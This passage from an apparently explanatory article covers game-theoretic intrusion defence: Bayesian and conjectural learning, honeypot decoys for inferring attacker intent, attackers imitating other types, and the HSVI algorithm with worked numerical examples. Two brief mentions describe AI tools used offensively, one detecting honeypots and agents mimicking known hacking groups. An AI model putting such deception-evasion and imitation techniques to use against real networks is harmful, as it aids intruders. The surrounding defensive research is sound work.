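2. draws one conjecture at random according to the weights, and updates the belief about the servers using the attacker strategy conjectured so far;
3. works out how an attacker would act if the drawn conjecture were true;
4. searches a few steps ahead for the best reply to that attacker, assuming that a simple base strategy takes over afterwards.

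The last step is called rollout. Under the defender's own conjecture, the resulting strategy is never worse than the base strategy. Hammar and colleagues also prove a bound on how far it is from the best reply, for conjectures that correctly predict the game over the $\ell$ steps of the search:

$$\lVert J_{\text{rollout}} - J^\star \rVert \le \frac{2\gamma^{\ell}}{1-\gamma}\, \lVert J_{\text{base}} - J^\star \rVert$$

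Here $J$ is the expected loss under each strategy, $J^\star$ is the lowest possible loss against that attacker, and the double bars denote the largest difference over all beliefs. With γ = 0.9, looking one step ahead gives a factor of 18, which is too large to be reassuring. The factor drops below 1 only at 29 steps, and the computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Rollout may do well with a short search, but this bound does not explain why.

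The guarantee about learning is more useful. If the true features of the game stay fixed, the weights concentrate on the conjectures that fit the observations best. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of

$$\ln \frac{\Pr(o \mid \text{truth})}{\Pr(o \mid \text{conjecture})}$$

over the observations that actually occur. Smaller values mean a better fit.

The best conjecture can still be wrong. Suppose the defender in the running example does not know that attempts succeed with probability 0.2, and considers only 0.1 and 0.4. When the host starts the period clean and the attacker makes an attempt, the probability of an alert is 15% under the first conjecture and 30% under the second, while the true probability is 20%. The divergences are about 0.009 and 0.026, so the weight moves slowly towards 0.1. The defender would need about 280 such periods, on average, to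 favour 0.1 by a hundred to one.

### Where the learning can settle

Hammar and colleagues show that if both players' behaviour also settles down, it reaches a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Each player then does the best they can given their conjectures, and no other conjecture on the list better fits the observations that this behaviour produces. A player may therefore see no reason to change even when they are badly wrong about the game.

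Behaviour need not settle down, as an example from Hammar and colleagues shows. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study a simpler problem in which a single decision maker chooses between two wrong models. As in conjectural online learning, the decision maker acts on a model drawn at random according to its current probability. They prove that these probabilities may keep shifting forever, even with unlimited data, in a pattern that is not a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

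Li and colleagues extend the method to games in which neither player sees everything. To avoid modeling beliefs about the opponent's beliefs, each player tracks only the hidden state and acts as if the opponent held the same belief about it. As a result, an attacker who has missed some alerts will not act as the defender expects, even if the defender has the attacker's strategy right, so a wrong strategy on the list may fit the evidence better than the correct one. Their equilibrium result does not cover an intruder who stays in the network for weeks, because it holds only when a new state is drawn at random every period, the players see each other's actions, and neither looks beyond the current period.

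### How well it worked

Hammar and colleagues tested the method on a network of 64 virtual servers with 10 types of attack. They built simulations from about 100,000 measurements of alerts on that network. In the first simulation, the defender did not know whether the attacker planned one or two steps ahead, and found the right answer after 5 time steps. In the second, the defender did not know whether 9 or 12 customers were using the network, and took 18 steps to choose correctly. When the number of customers changed at every step, the weights never settled. In a third simulation, every attack succeeded, but the defender's conjectures for the success rate went no higher than 0.8. The weights still converged on the conjecture that fit best.

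Learning slows as the number of conjectures grows. The method converged in 6.7 minutes with two possible planning horizons for the attacker and in 137 minutes with eight. Fictitious play, the slower of two established learning methods, needed about 4,800 minutes, and heuristic search value iteration did not converge. Hammar and colleagues warn against comparing these times directly because the other methods search for a Nash equilibrium, a more demanding goal.

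The fifth test ran on the virtual network itself and compared conjectural online learning with the intrusion prevention system Snort. The defender had to decide which internet addresses to block. Snort blocked little customer traffic when it acted only on high-priority alerts, but it stopped more of the attacker's traffic when it acted on medium-priority alerts. Conjectural online learning was among the best on both measures, and it adapted when the mix of alerts changed halfway through.

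However, this was an easy test of learning. The defender's list contained only two conjectures about the alerts, one correct before the change and the other correct after it, and the attacker followed a fixed strategy of attacking at every step. The result shows that the defender can switch between two known situations on a realistic network, but not how the method performs there against an attack that is not on the list.

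### Rounding the belief

Even for one host, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and learning the model does not reduce their number. *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification through Bayesian Learning* (Hammar and Li, 2025) combines Bayesian learning with quantised beliefs, rounding each belief to a point on a grid. Hammar and Alpcan use a grid whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/ρ, where ρ is the resolution. They prove that the values calculated on the grid approach the true values as ρ increases, provided the model of the game is correct.

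With ρ = 10, the running example has only 11 possible beliefs. A game with 65 states, like the one with 64 servers, would have about 700 billion, so a large game needs either a much coarser grid or a simpler description of the state.

A coarse grid can erase important differences between beliefs. With ρ = 2, the only beliefs in the running example are 0, 0.5 and 1, so both updated beliefs in the table, 0.4 and 0.7, round to 0.5. Rounding can also reduce a small belief to zero. A defender who starts at 0.1, assumes an inactive attacker and sees no alert updates to 0.047, which rounds to zero even with ρ = 10. No later alert can then raise the belief while the defender still assumes the attacker is inactive.

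## Inferring the attacker's intent

A defender who knows that an intruder is on a host still has to guess what the intruder wants. A thief will look for records to copy and a saboteur for settings to change, so a decoy that attracts one may not attract the other.

### Intent as part of the state

Models usually represent intent as a type, a hidden part of the state that never changes. In the running example, the state could record whether the attacker is a thief or a saboteur as well as whether the host is compromised, which gives four states instead of two. The attacker knows their type. The defender starts with a prior probability for each type, perhaps based on past incidents, and updates it with Bayes' rule after each observation. Recovering the host resets the probability of compromise to zero but does not change the attacker's type, so old alerts can still be useful evidence about intent.

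A one-sided POSG can include types in this way because the attacker already sees the whole state. But in a zero-sum game, the limit on the defender's expected loss then holds only on average over the prior on types, so a defender who thinks saboteurs are rare may do badly against one.

### Actions that separate the types

Suppose the defender believes that the attacker is equally likely to be a thief or a saboteur, and that both always begin by searching the host's files. The defender then learns nothing about intent from seeing a file search. The defender plants a fake customer database, which a thief would copy with probability 0.8 and a saboteur with probability 0.1.

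| What the defender sees | Probability if thief | Probability if saboteur | New belief that it is a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file search | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The attacker copies the decoy | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| The attacker leaves the decoy alone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

In *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, Huang and Zhu (2018) call a strategy pooling if every type takes the same action and separating if each type takes a different one. The file search is pooling behaviour. The decoy comes close to separating the types because it offers something only the thief wants.

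Attacker types can be hard to tell apart even when they act differently. Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020), in *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*, point out that an attacker looking for a vulnerability goes through files and lists services, which in the logs may look like a search for data. They conclude that intent is difficult to infer from an attacker's first few actions without bait.

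### Modelling the attacker's beliefs to a fixed depth

The method uses an interactive POMDP, in which the hidden state includes a model of the other player. Each model of the attacker consists of a frame and the attacker's current belief about the host. The frame covers what the attacker can do and observe, how their actions affect the host, and what they want. It serves as the attacker's type and stays fixed, while the belief changes as the attacker explores the host.

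This could lead to an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, so the modeller sets a maximum depth. A level-0 attacker has beliefs about the host but does not reason about a defender. A level-1 defender has beliefs about the host and about level-0 attackers, a level-2 attacker has beliefs about level-1 defenders, and so on. The defender in Shinde and colleagues' main experiments is at level 1. For each model of the attacker, this defender

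1. works out the best action for an attacker with that frame and belief;
2. predicts what the attacker might then see, and how their belief would change;
3. makes the model more or less probable according to how well the predicted action fits the defender's own observations.

Adding up the probabilities of all the models with the same frame gives the probability of that attacker type. The experiments start with 100 models, and the number grows during play because the attacker in each model could have made several different observations.

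### One host, three types of attacker

The game takes place on a single honeypot host. Its state has 11 variables, such as the attacker's privileges and whether each kind of fake data is present. Two variables have three values and nine have two, which gives 3² × 2⁹ = 4,608 states. A complete table of transition probabilities would need more than 21 million entries for each pair of actions. Shinde and colleagues use a factored model, which is smaller because each variable depends on only a few others and the model stores repeated values once.

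| Attacker type | Goal | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| Data thief | Copy sensitive data, such as employees' private records | Search for the data; if that fails, gain higher privileges and search again |
| Data manipulator | Alter critical data, such as databases or service settings | The same, but critical data is easier to find because it is kept in well-known places |
| Persistent threat | Gain permanent access with full privileges | Look for a vulnerability, use it to raise privileges, then secure access |

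The defender can add or remove either kind of fake data, install a vulnerability, make the attacker's privileges look higher or lower than they are, or do nothing. It notices whenever the attacker uses a decoy, but the logs give only uncertain evidence of other actions. The attacker cannot tell fake data from real data but does notice data of an unexpected kind. Shinde and colleagues assume that a host holds only one kind of valuable data, so an attacker who finds both kinds suspects a trap and leaves.

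In *Active Cyber Deception and Attacker Intent Recognition Using Factored Interactive POMDPs* (Shinde, 2020), the defender gets no reward for identifying the attacker's type. It receives a small reward for each step the attacker stays and a small penalty when the attacker leaves, so it learns about intent only because a longer stay produces more evidence. In one simulation, the defender took the attacker for a manipulator and planted fake critical data. When later observations did not fit, it replaced this with fake sensitive data before the attacker had found the critical data.

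### The experiments

Shinde and colleagues compared this adaptive defender with two passive ones, one that used no decoys and one that put every decoy and vulnerability in place at the start. Each defender faced 30 simulated attacks by attackers of randomly chosen types. The researchers ran another 30 trials on a real host, where a program carried out the attacks with working exploits and the defender read the system's logs.

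The results in the table come from Shinde's thesis. Cross-entropy here is minus the logarithm of the defender's final probability for the attacker's true type. A perfect score is 0, and a defender who considers all three types equally likely scores 1.10, assuming natural logarithms.

| Defender | Steps before the attacker left (simulation) | Cross-entropy (simulation) | Steps before the attacker left (real host) | Cross-entropy (real host) |
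|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 5.90 | 0.153 | 5.90 | 0.068 |
| No decoys | 4.30 | 0.649 | 4.44 | 0.410 |
| All decoys | 3.26 | 0.451 | 3.86 | 0.256 |

In simulation, the adaptive defender's score corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the true type, compared with 0.52 without decoys and 0.64 with all of them. The adaptive defender's advantages in cross-entropy are about two to three times their standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. The conference version, *Cyber Attack Intent Recognition and Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs* (Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar, 2021), gives slightly different simulated stays of 5.81, 4.42 and 2.93 steps, with the defenders in the same order.

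The real-host trials show that the decoys and log analysis work on an actual machine. They provide little evidence about whether the defender could recognise a real attacker's intent, because the attacking program followed the same three strategies that were on the defender's list. Many ransomware gangs combine two of these strategies, copying sensitive data and encrypting critical data. Against such a gang, the defender's probabilities for the three types would still add up to 1, and it might become nearly certain of a type that describes only half of the attack.

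The comparison with the all-decoys defender also depends on the assumption that a host holds only one kind of valuable data. Having both decoys would be less suspicious on a server that would normally hold both staff records and a critical database.

### Attackers who suspect a honeypot

The attackers in these experiments did not expect decoys. When Shinde and colleagues tested a level-2 defender that believed attackers assigned a 0.1 probability to decoys, the attackers often left quickly.

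Shinde and Doshi (2024), in *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception*, examined suspicion more closely in a modified version of the game, with a level-3 defender and a level-2 attacker. In 100 simulations, a rational attacker stayed for an average of 2.37 steps and a biased attacker for 6.26. The rational attacker recognised the honeypot while searching its files and accounts, and so drew no conclusion from the defender's failure to react. The biased attacker did not distinguish honeypots from important systems, took the lack of reaction as a sign of a weak defender, and gave too little weight to contrary evidence.

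The rational attacker tried only 1.19 different kinds of action on average, mostly searching for files, while the biased one tried 4. An attacker who leaves after a file search reveals almost nothing about their intent to the defender. The method therefore works best on attackers who do not think about honeypots, but they may need little prompting to do so. In tests described in *Rouxii* (2026), an AI program that probes systems for weaknesses correctly identified 19% of honeypots by default and 97% when instructed to expect deception.

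### Types in equilibrium play

Huang and Zhu instead use a dynamic Bayesian game, in which either player may have a private type. A network user may be legitimate or an attacker, and the defender may have strong or weak security. The game has a fixed number of stages. Each player sees the other's actions and updates its beliefs about the other's type.

The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as in Hammar and colleagues' game. Because beliefs and strategies depend on each other, Huang and Zhu guess the beliefs for every stage, calculate strategies backward from the last stage, update the beliefs forward from the first, and repeat until nothing changes. They treat a failure to converge as proof that no equilibrium exists, but this kind of procedure can also cycle when one does. They also define an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by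 changing strategy.

Their example has three stages. In the first, a user emails an ordinary employee, the chief executive or a fake employee whose profile the defender has put online. Legitimate users never write to the fake employee, so an email to that address proves that the sender is an attacker. In the second stage, the user may ask for higher privileges, as both attackers and legitimate users do. In the third, the user may access a chemical plant's sensors.

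The decoy is less convincing as a model of deception because the attacker can knowingly choose the action "email the fake employee," and Huang and Zhu have to add a "faked reward" to make it attractive. The example is only an illustration, with most payoffs left as symbols and no experiment.

| | Interactive POMDP | Dynamic Bayesian game |
|---|---|---|
| How the players reason | To a fixed depth | Each strategy is a best reply to the other |
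| What the modeller has to specify | A list of attacker models, including their initial beliefs | The possible types, their payoffs, and prior probabilities known to the players |
| What the defender sees | Uncertain evidence of actions | The other player's actions |
| What the solution offers | A good reply to the attackers on the list | Strategies that neither player gains by changing alone |

### Attackers who imitate another type

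An attacker who knows that the defender is trying to infer their intent may act like a different type. If the saboteur in the earlier example copied the fake database as often as the thief does, with probability 0.8, the defender's belief would stay at 0.5.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can gain by imitating another type of attacker. In its example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher chooses one to attack. Type A poachers value area 1 more than area 2, while type B poachers value both equally. The ranger's best strategy is to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time against type A and half the time against type B. Poachers of either type get an average payoff of 0 if they act on their true preferences. But if type A acts like type B, the ranger patrols area 1 less often and type A's average payoff rises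 to 1.

The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 just over half the time against type B. Type B then prefers to attack area 2, so a type A poacher imitating type B must also attack there, where it has little to gain. This policy lowers the ranger's payoff by about 0.005 when the poacher is type B, but if both types are equally likely, it raises the ranger's average payoff from 0 to 0.2475. Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come meaningfully close to the best policy in every case.

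The ranger's solution works by making imitation interfere with the attacker's own goal. A saboteur loses little by copying a fake database, so the copying is weak evidence that the attacker is a thief if the saboteur knows that the defender is watching. A thief who wants to pass for a saboteur has to leave the customer records alone, which defeats the purpose of the attack for as long as the pretence lasts.

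The equilibrium of a dynamic Bayesian game accounts for one type of attacker imitating another. If saboteurs gain by copying the database, the defender expects them to do so and does not treat the copying as proof of a thief. The defender is not misled, but may never learn the attacker's type. This approach requires knowing what each type wants and assuming that attackers play the equilibrium.

Shinde and colleagues' level-1 defender has no such protection, because it assumes that attackers do not reason about a defender and so would not act to mislead one. A level-3 defender could allow for a level-2 attacker who imitates another type, but a level-4 attacker could exploit that. Shinde leaves attackers' counter-deception to future work. The 2024 experiments include an attacker who can recognise a honeypot, but not one who pretends to have a different goal. Interactive POMDPs are therefore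 better suited to attackers who follow familiar routines than to those who adapt to the defender's inferences.

AI may be making it easier to imitate known hacking groups. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to act as five such groups. In the ten experiments on a simulated company network, 55–80% of the techniques the agents used matched those documented for the group they were imitating. This makes familiar techniques weaker evidence of who is attacking and why. Many groups share techniques, however, so the match does not show that the agents would fool an analyst.

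### Where the types come from

Both frameworks need a list of types before the game starts. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as a limitation of the 2021 method. In it, Shinde and Doshi try to infer attackers' preferences from their actions, using logs of six attacks from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. For each attack, they estimate how much weight the attacker gave to six features, including causing damage, erasing evidence and staying for a long time.

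Attackers' actions do not always reflect their preferences. All six attackers appeared to place a high value on "attributability", or doing things that help investigators identify them. The method counts contact with an outside control server as a sign of this preference, but attackers may contact such a server only because they need it to run the attack. The reference answers used to check the results also come from actions in the same attacks, so agreement with them does not show that the method found the attackers' real motives.

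## Heuristic search value iteration, step by step

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) keeps beliefs exact instead of rounding them to a grid, but it calculates values only at beliefs that could arise from the starting one. At each of these beliefs, it narrows the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the true value. It stops when the bounds are close enough at the starting belief.

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2004) introduced the algorithm for problems with a single decision maker. On some standard test problems, it ran more than 100 times faster than the best comparable methods of the time. A user can interrupt it at any point and get a strategy with a proven limit on how far it falls short of the best one. A new implementation, described in *Point-based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2005), brought further speedups of more than 100 times.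 Horák and colleagues extended the algorithm to one-sided POSGs in 2017 and published the full theory in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

Plain value iteration, the exact alternative, improves the values at all beliefs at once. In a POMDP, it represents the value function as a set of linear pieces. Without pruning, each round turns n pieces into |A| × n^|O|, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations. With two actions and two observations, a single piece becomes 2, 8, 128 and then 32,768 pieces over four rounds.

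### Why the value function is convex

The uninformed player, here the defender, maximizes the payoff, so losses become negative payoffs. The equilibrium loss of about 1.7 in the running example therefore becomes a value of about −1.7.

Suppose the defender settles on one strategy for the whole game. The attacker sees the true state before acting and can choose the most damaging reply to that strategy in each state separately. If the strategy guarantees the defender α(s) when the game starts in state s, then at belief b it guarantees

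$$\alpha(b) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,\alpha(s)$$

This is a straight line in b when there are two states and a flat surface when there are more. The defender can choose a different strategy for each starting belief, so the value function $V^*(b)$ is the highest of these lines or surfaces at b. Taking the highest always gives a convex function, so $V^*$ never bulges upward.

In the running example, two lines are enough. The first gives the value of waiting now and recovering whenever an alert follows a period of waiting, which is −1.72 if the host is clean and −3.29 if it is compromised. The second gives the value of recovering now and then following the same rule, which is −0.5 − 0.9 × 1.72 = −2.05 in both states because recovery always leaves the host clean. The lines cross at a belief of about 0.21, which explains the recovery threshold of about 0.2.

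As in games with public signals, convexity means learning the state before playing never hurts. At a belief of 0.5, the defender's value is −2.05. A defender who could inspect the host once before the first move would get −1.72 half the time and −2.05 the other half, or −1.88 on average. One inspection therefore raises the defender's value by about 0.16.

The argument works only if the attacker knows the state. Otherwise, the attacker would have to choose one reply for both states, so the value of a fixed strategy would no longer be a straight line in the defender's belief.

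### A bound from below and a bound from above

HSVI stores a finite set Γ of lines, which the literature calls α-vectors. The lower bound is the highest of them:

$$V_{LB}(b) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \sum_{s} b(s)\,\alpha(s)$$

The lower bound cannot exceed the true value because, for each line, the defender has a strategy that guarantees at least that much. Adding a line never lowers the bound. The first line can come from any strategy, and "always recover" gives a flat line at −5. Horák starts from a strategy that picks every action with equal probability. In the running example, that would give a tighter initial bound, about −3.20 for a clean host and −3.98 for a compromised one, but the flat line makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

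The upper bound uses points instead of lines. Each point $(b_i, y_i)$ records that the value at belief $b_i$ is at most $y_i$. Because the value function is convex, it cannot rise above a straight line drawn between two such points, so a few points limit the value at every belief between them. The full formula is

$$V_{UB}(b) = \min_{\lambda} \Big[ \sum_i \lambda_i y_i + \delta \,\Big\lVert b - \sum_i \lambda_i b_i \Big\rVert_1 \Big]$$

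where the weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. The second term covers beliefs a short distance from the mixture of stored points. It uses the fact that the value cannot change faster than δ per unit of distance, where δ is half the difference between the largest and smallest possible total payoffs, and the distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Total payoffs in the running example lie between −10 and 0, so δ = 5. The value changes much more slowly than that, and the second term plays no part in the calculations below, but the convergence proof relies on it.

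For the first points, the algorithm solves an easier game in which the defender sees the state. That defender recovers the host only when it is compromised, so the two values satisfy

$$V_{clean} = 0.9\,(0.8\,V_{clean} + 0.2\,V_{comp}), \qquad V_{comp} = -0.5 + 0.9\,V_{clean}$$

which gives −0.763 and −1.186. Seeing the state cannot hurt the defender, so the true values are no higher.

With both bounds, the user knows how large the remaining error can be. RTDP-Bel, another method for POMDPs, keeps a single estimate for each cell of a grid. It performs well in practice, but Horák and colleagues point out that its estimates may oscillate and are not guaranteed to bound the true value from above or below.

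### Solving one period as a game

To improve the bounds at a belief, HSVI solves a stage game, which covers one period and uses a bound as the value of everything afterwards. For a value function V, the stage game at belief b has the value

$$[HV](b) = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}[R] + \gamma \sum_{a_1,o} \Pr(a_1,o)\, V(b'_{a_1,\pi_2,o}) \Big\}$$

Here $b'$ is the defender's belief after action $a_1$ and observation o, calculated with the attacker's stage strategy $\pi_2$. Calculating HV at a belief is called a backup. If V is wrong by at most C at every belief, HV is wrong by at most γC, so repeated backups at all beliefs would converge to the true value function.

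With the lower bound, the stage game is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves exactly. The defender chooses the probability of each action and, for each action and observation, which stored lines to rely on afterwards. The program is to maximize $\sum_s b(s)v(s)$ subject to

$$v(s) \le \sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1)R(s,a_1,a_2) + \gamma\sum_{a_1,o,s'} T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,\hat\alpha_{a_1,o}(s') \quad \text{for every } s, a_2$$

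$$\hat\alpha_{a_1,o}(s') = \sum_i \hat\lambda_i^{a_1,o}\alpha_i(s'), \qquad \sum_i \hat\lambda_i^{a_1,o} = \pi_1(a_1), \qquad \sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1) = 1$$

with all probabilities and weights non-negative. The first constraint makes v(s) the defender's payoff against the worst attacker action in state s. The running example has four such constraints, one for each combination of a state and an attacker action. The obvious way to write the problem multiplies two unknowns, the probability of an action and the weight on a later line. Horák replaces each product with a single unknown, $\hat\lambda$, which makes the program linear.

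The numbers v(s) in the solution form a new line for Γ, valid at every belief. Updating the upper bound requires a similar program from the attacker's side, which uses the envelope of points instead of the lines. The solution to this program is one number, which gives a new point at b.

### One backup by hand

Suppose the running example starts with a belief of 0.28 that the host is compromised. At this belief, the lower bound is −5 and the upper bound is 0.72 × (−0.763) + 0.28 × (−1.186) = −0.881. A defender who waits expects to lose 0.28 in this period, while one who recovers the host loses 0.5 for certain.

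| Stage game | Defender waits | Defender recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, any attacker action | −0.28 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.78 | −0.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5 |
| Upper bound, attacker attempts | −0.28 + 0.9 × (−0.942) = −1.128 | −0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.763) = −1.186 |
| Upper bound, attacker waits | −0.28 + 0.9 × (−0.881) = −1.073 | −0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.763) = −1.186 |

The −0.942 in the second row is the upper bound at 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.424, the probability of compromise after an attempt. Alerts would move the belief up or down from 0.424, but the starting upper bound is linear, so its average is the same with or without them. In both games the defender's best action is to wait, and in the upper-bound game the attacker responds with an attempt. The backup therefore raises the lower bound from −5 to −4.78 and reduces the upper bound from −0.881 to −1.128.

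The update also improves the bounds at other beliefs. The new line has value −4.5 for a clean host and −5.5 for a compromised one, the defender's payoffs from waiting once and recovering in every later period. This line lies above the old one at every belief below 0.5. The new point lowers the upper bound at every belief strictly between 0 and 1.

However, waiting is the wrong choice. The true value at 0.28 is −2.05, which the defender achieves by recovering immediately. The bounds are still 3.65 apart, too far to show which action is better.

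### Choosing the next belief

HSVI works in trials. Each trial starts from the initial belief and follows one imagined course of the game, as follows:

1. Solve both stage games at the current belief and update the bounds.
2. For every defender action and observation, calculate the next belief.
3. Measure how far the gap between the bounds at each next belief exceeds the limit for that depth. This is the excess gap.
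4. Multiply each excess gap by the probability of the action and observation that lead to it.
5. If the largest result is positive, move to that belief and start again at step 1. Otherwise, stop going forward.
6. Return through the visited beliefs in reverse order and update the bounds at each one again.

The 2017 version updates the bounds only on the way back, while the version in Horák's thesis also updates them on the way out. Updating on the way back helps because the values of later beliefs have improved by then. The algorithm runs trials until the gap between the bounds at the initial belief is no more than ε, the precision the user asked for.

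In steps 2 and 4, the attacker follows its strategy from the lower-bound game and the defender its strategy from the upper-bound game, so each player is as optimistic as the bounds allow. This choice comes from a lemma in the convergence proof, which states that after a backup, the gap at a belief is at most γ times the largest gap at the next beliefs these two strategies can reach. Beliefs that only other strategies would reach can keep a wide gap without affecting the result.

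In the example, the flat lower bound makes the attacker indifferent, so suppose it attempts a compromise. The defender waits, then sees either an alert, with probability 0.31, or no alert, with probability 0.69. Its new belief is 0.82 after an alert and 0.25 after no alert. The gap is slightly wider after an alert (3.83 compared with 3.66), but no alert is more than twice as likely, so the trial moves to the belief of 0.25.

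In a backup at 0.25, recovery is now the better action in both games, with values of −4.55 and −1.186. If the trial turned back here, a second backup at 0.28 would bring the bounds to −4.375 and −1.186. It would instead continue to a belief of 0, because the defender's upper-bound strategy at 0.25 is to recover, which leaves the host clean. A backup at 0 lowers the upper bound there from −0.763 to −0.886, correcting some of the overestimate that came from letting the defender see the state.

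### Why the search ends

Because discounting shrinks the effect of later errors, the POMDP version of HSVI allows a gap of εγ⁻ᵗ at depth t. This limit eventually exceeds the range of possible payoffs, so the trial has to stop. In a POMDP, each action and observation lead to one next belief, so only finitely many beliefs can be reached within that depth.

The game version needs more care. An attacker who changes the probability of an attempt from 0.50 to 0.51 gives the defender a slightly different belief. A search could therefore keep finding new beliefs next to ones where it had already narrowed the gap. To rule this out, Horák and colleagues set a stricter limit, ρ(t), which includes a safety margin:

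$$\rho(0) = \varepsilon, \qquad \rho(t+1) = \frac{\rho(t) - 2\delta D}{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < D < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}{2\delta}$$

The excess gap at depth $t$ is $V_{UB}(b) - V_{LB}(b) - \rho(t)$. $D$ is a small distance between beliefs. The condition on $D$ ensures that $\rho(t)$ still grows without limit, so every trial ends.

When a trial stops going forward at a belief, the backup there leaves the gap between the bounds at least 2δD below the limit. Each bound can change by at most δ per unit of distance, so the gap can change by at most 2δ per unit. The gap therefore also meets the limit at all beliefs within distance D, and no later trial can end at any of them at the same depth. Only finitely many beliefs can all be more than D apart, so the algorithm finishes after finitely many trials.

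This argument proves that the algorithm ends but gives little indication of how soon. With ε = 0.1 and D = 0.0005 in the running example, trials can be up to 51 periods long, and about 4,000 of them could end at each depth. A third state would raise the number per depth to about eight million. These are worst-case limits, and the search usually needs far fewer trials because each backup improves the bounds over a wide area.

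The theorem applies to any zero-sum one-sided POSG with finitely many states, actions and observations, a discount factor below 1 and known probabilities. Games where neither player sees everything need a different description of the value function. Horák and Bošanský provide one for games with public signals, and *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) provides one for the general zero-sum case.

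### Turning the bounds into strategies

In a POMDP, a decision maker with good bounds can look one period ahead and take the best action for the current belief. Horák uses the game of matching pennies to show why this can fail for the uninformed player in a game. One player secretly sets a coin to heads or tails, and the other guesses which, winning 1 for a correct guess and losing 1 for a wrong one. At equilibrium the first player chooses each side half the time, so the guesser's belief is 0.5 and either guess has an expected payoff of 0. Under that belief, always guessing tails is as good as any other strategy, but an opponent who learns of this habit will always choose heads, and the guesser will lose every time.

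The remedy is to carry forward a promise as well as a belief. The promise is a line that gives a minimum payoff for each state. It starts as the line that is highest at the initial belief. In each period the defender

1. solves the lower-bound stage game again, with the added requirement that the solution pays at least the promised amount in every state;
2. draws an action at random with the probabilities in the solution;
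3. takes the line that the solution assigns to that action and the resulting observation as the next promise.

In matching pennies, the promise before the guess is a payoff of 0 whether the coin shows heads or tails. Always guessing tails breaks this promise because it gives a payoff of −1 if the coin shows heads. Only guessing heads and tails with equal probability keeps it. The method adapts an idea from poker-playing programs.

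The guarantee survives even if a real attacker's behaviour makes the defender's belief wrong, because the promise holds in each state separately.

The attacker's strategy is simpler because the attacker can calculate the defender's belief and only has to solve the upper-bound stage game at that belief in each period. This keeps the defender's payoff at or below the upper bound at the initial belief, while the defender's strategy guarantees at least the lower bound. Once the gap between the bounds is no more than ε, the pair of strategies has exploitability of at most ε.

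The bounds are also usable before the algorithm finishes. After one backup at 0.28, the defender has a strategy that loses no more than 4.78 on average, though recovering at once would reduce this to 2.05. A practical drawback is that the defender's software has to solve further optimization problems in every period of play, since the algorithm does not produce a list of rules for an administrator to follow.

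### The original experiments

Horák and colleagues tested the algorithm on three kinds of game, none of them set in a computer network. In the pursuit games, two pursuers on a three-row grid hunt an evader they cannot see. In the search games, guards patrol two checkpoint zones while an intruder tries to cross. The intruder leaves traces but can spend a move erasing them. In the patrolling games, a patroller moves around a random graph of 7 to 15 locations. The patroller has three or four steps to reach a location under attack, but does not know whether an attack has begun.

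The researchers scaled the payoffs to a range of 100, normally used a discount factor of 0.95, and counted a game as solved when the gap was no more than 1.

| Game | States | Transitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 3 × 3 grid | 143 | 2,671 | 9 seconds on average |
| Pursuit, 3 × 6 grid | 1,299 | 34,807 | 3.5 hours |
| Search, two guards in the first zone and one in the second | 4,656 | 121,239 | Within 27 minutes |
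| Search, one guard in each zone | 964 | 9,633 | 3.5 hours |
| Patrolling, three steps to respond | Up to 856 | Up to 6,409 | Under 12 minutes for every graph |
| Patrolling, four steps to respond, 13 locations | Up to 856 | Up to 6,409 | 60% solved within 10 hours |

The number of states does not reliably predict how hard a game is to solve. The search game with 964 states took almost eight times as long as the one with 4,656. Horák and colleagues attribute this to coordination, which is harder with only one guard in the first zone. Similarly, patrolling games that took minutes to solve often remained unsolved after 10 hours when the response time was one step longer. Horák and colleagues describe the average gap in the unsolved games as reasonably small, so the algorithm still produced useful bounds.

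The algorithm also did well against methods designed for a single type of game. Its running times on the three-step patrolling games were generally shorter than those reported for a specialized algorithm, and in the pursuit games they grew about as fast as those of an earlier pursuit-only method. These results are good evidence that a general solver need not be slower than a specialized one.

The sizes are more of a concern for cybersecurity, because twelve hosts that can each be clean or compromised already have 4,096 states, close to the largest game in the table. That game was tractable partly because the guards knew their own positions. Horák's implementation splits the states into groups that the uninformed player can always tell apart, so each belief covers only one group. A defender who knows which hosts have which patches could split the states the same way, but this does not help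 with the hosts' hidden compromise status.

### Where the cost grows

Solving the linear programs takes most of the computation. Each program has a constraint for every combination of a state and an attacker action, and an unknown for every combination of a defender action, an observation and a next state. It also has a weight for each stored line for every combination of an action and an observation, so the programs grow as the search adds lines. The implementation limits this growth by discarding lines and points that no longer affect the bounds, which does not weaken the guarantee.

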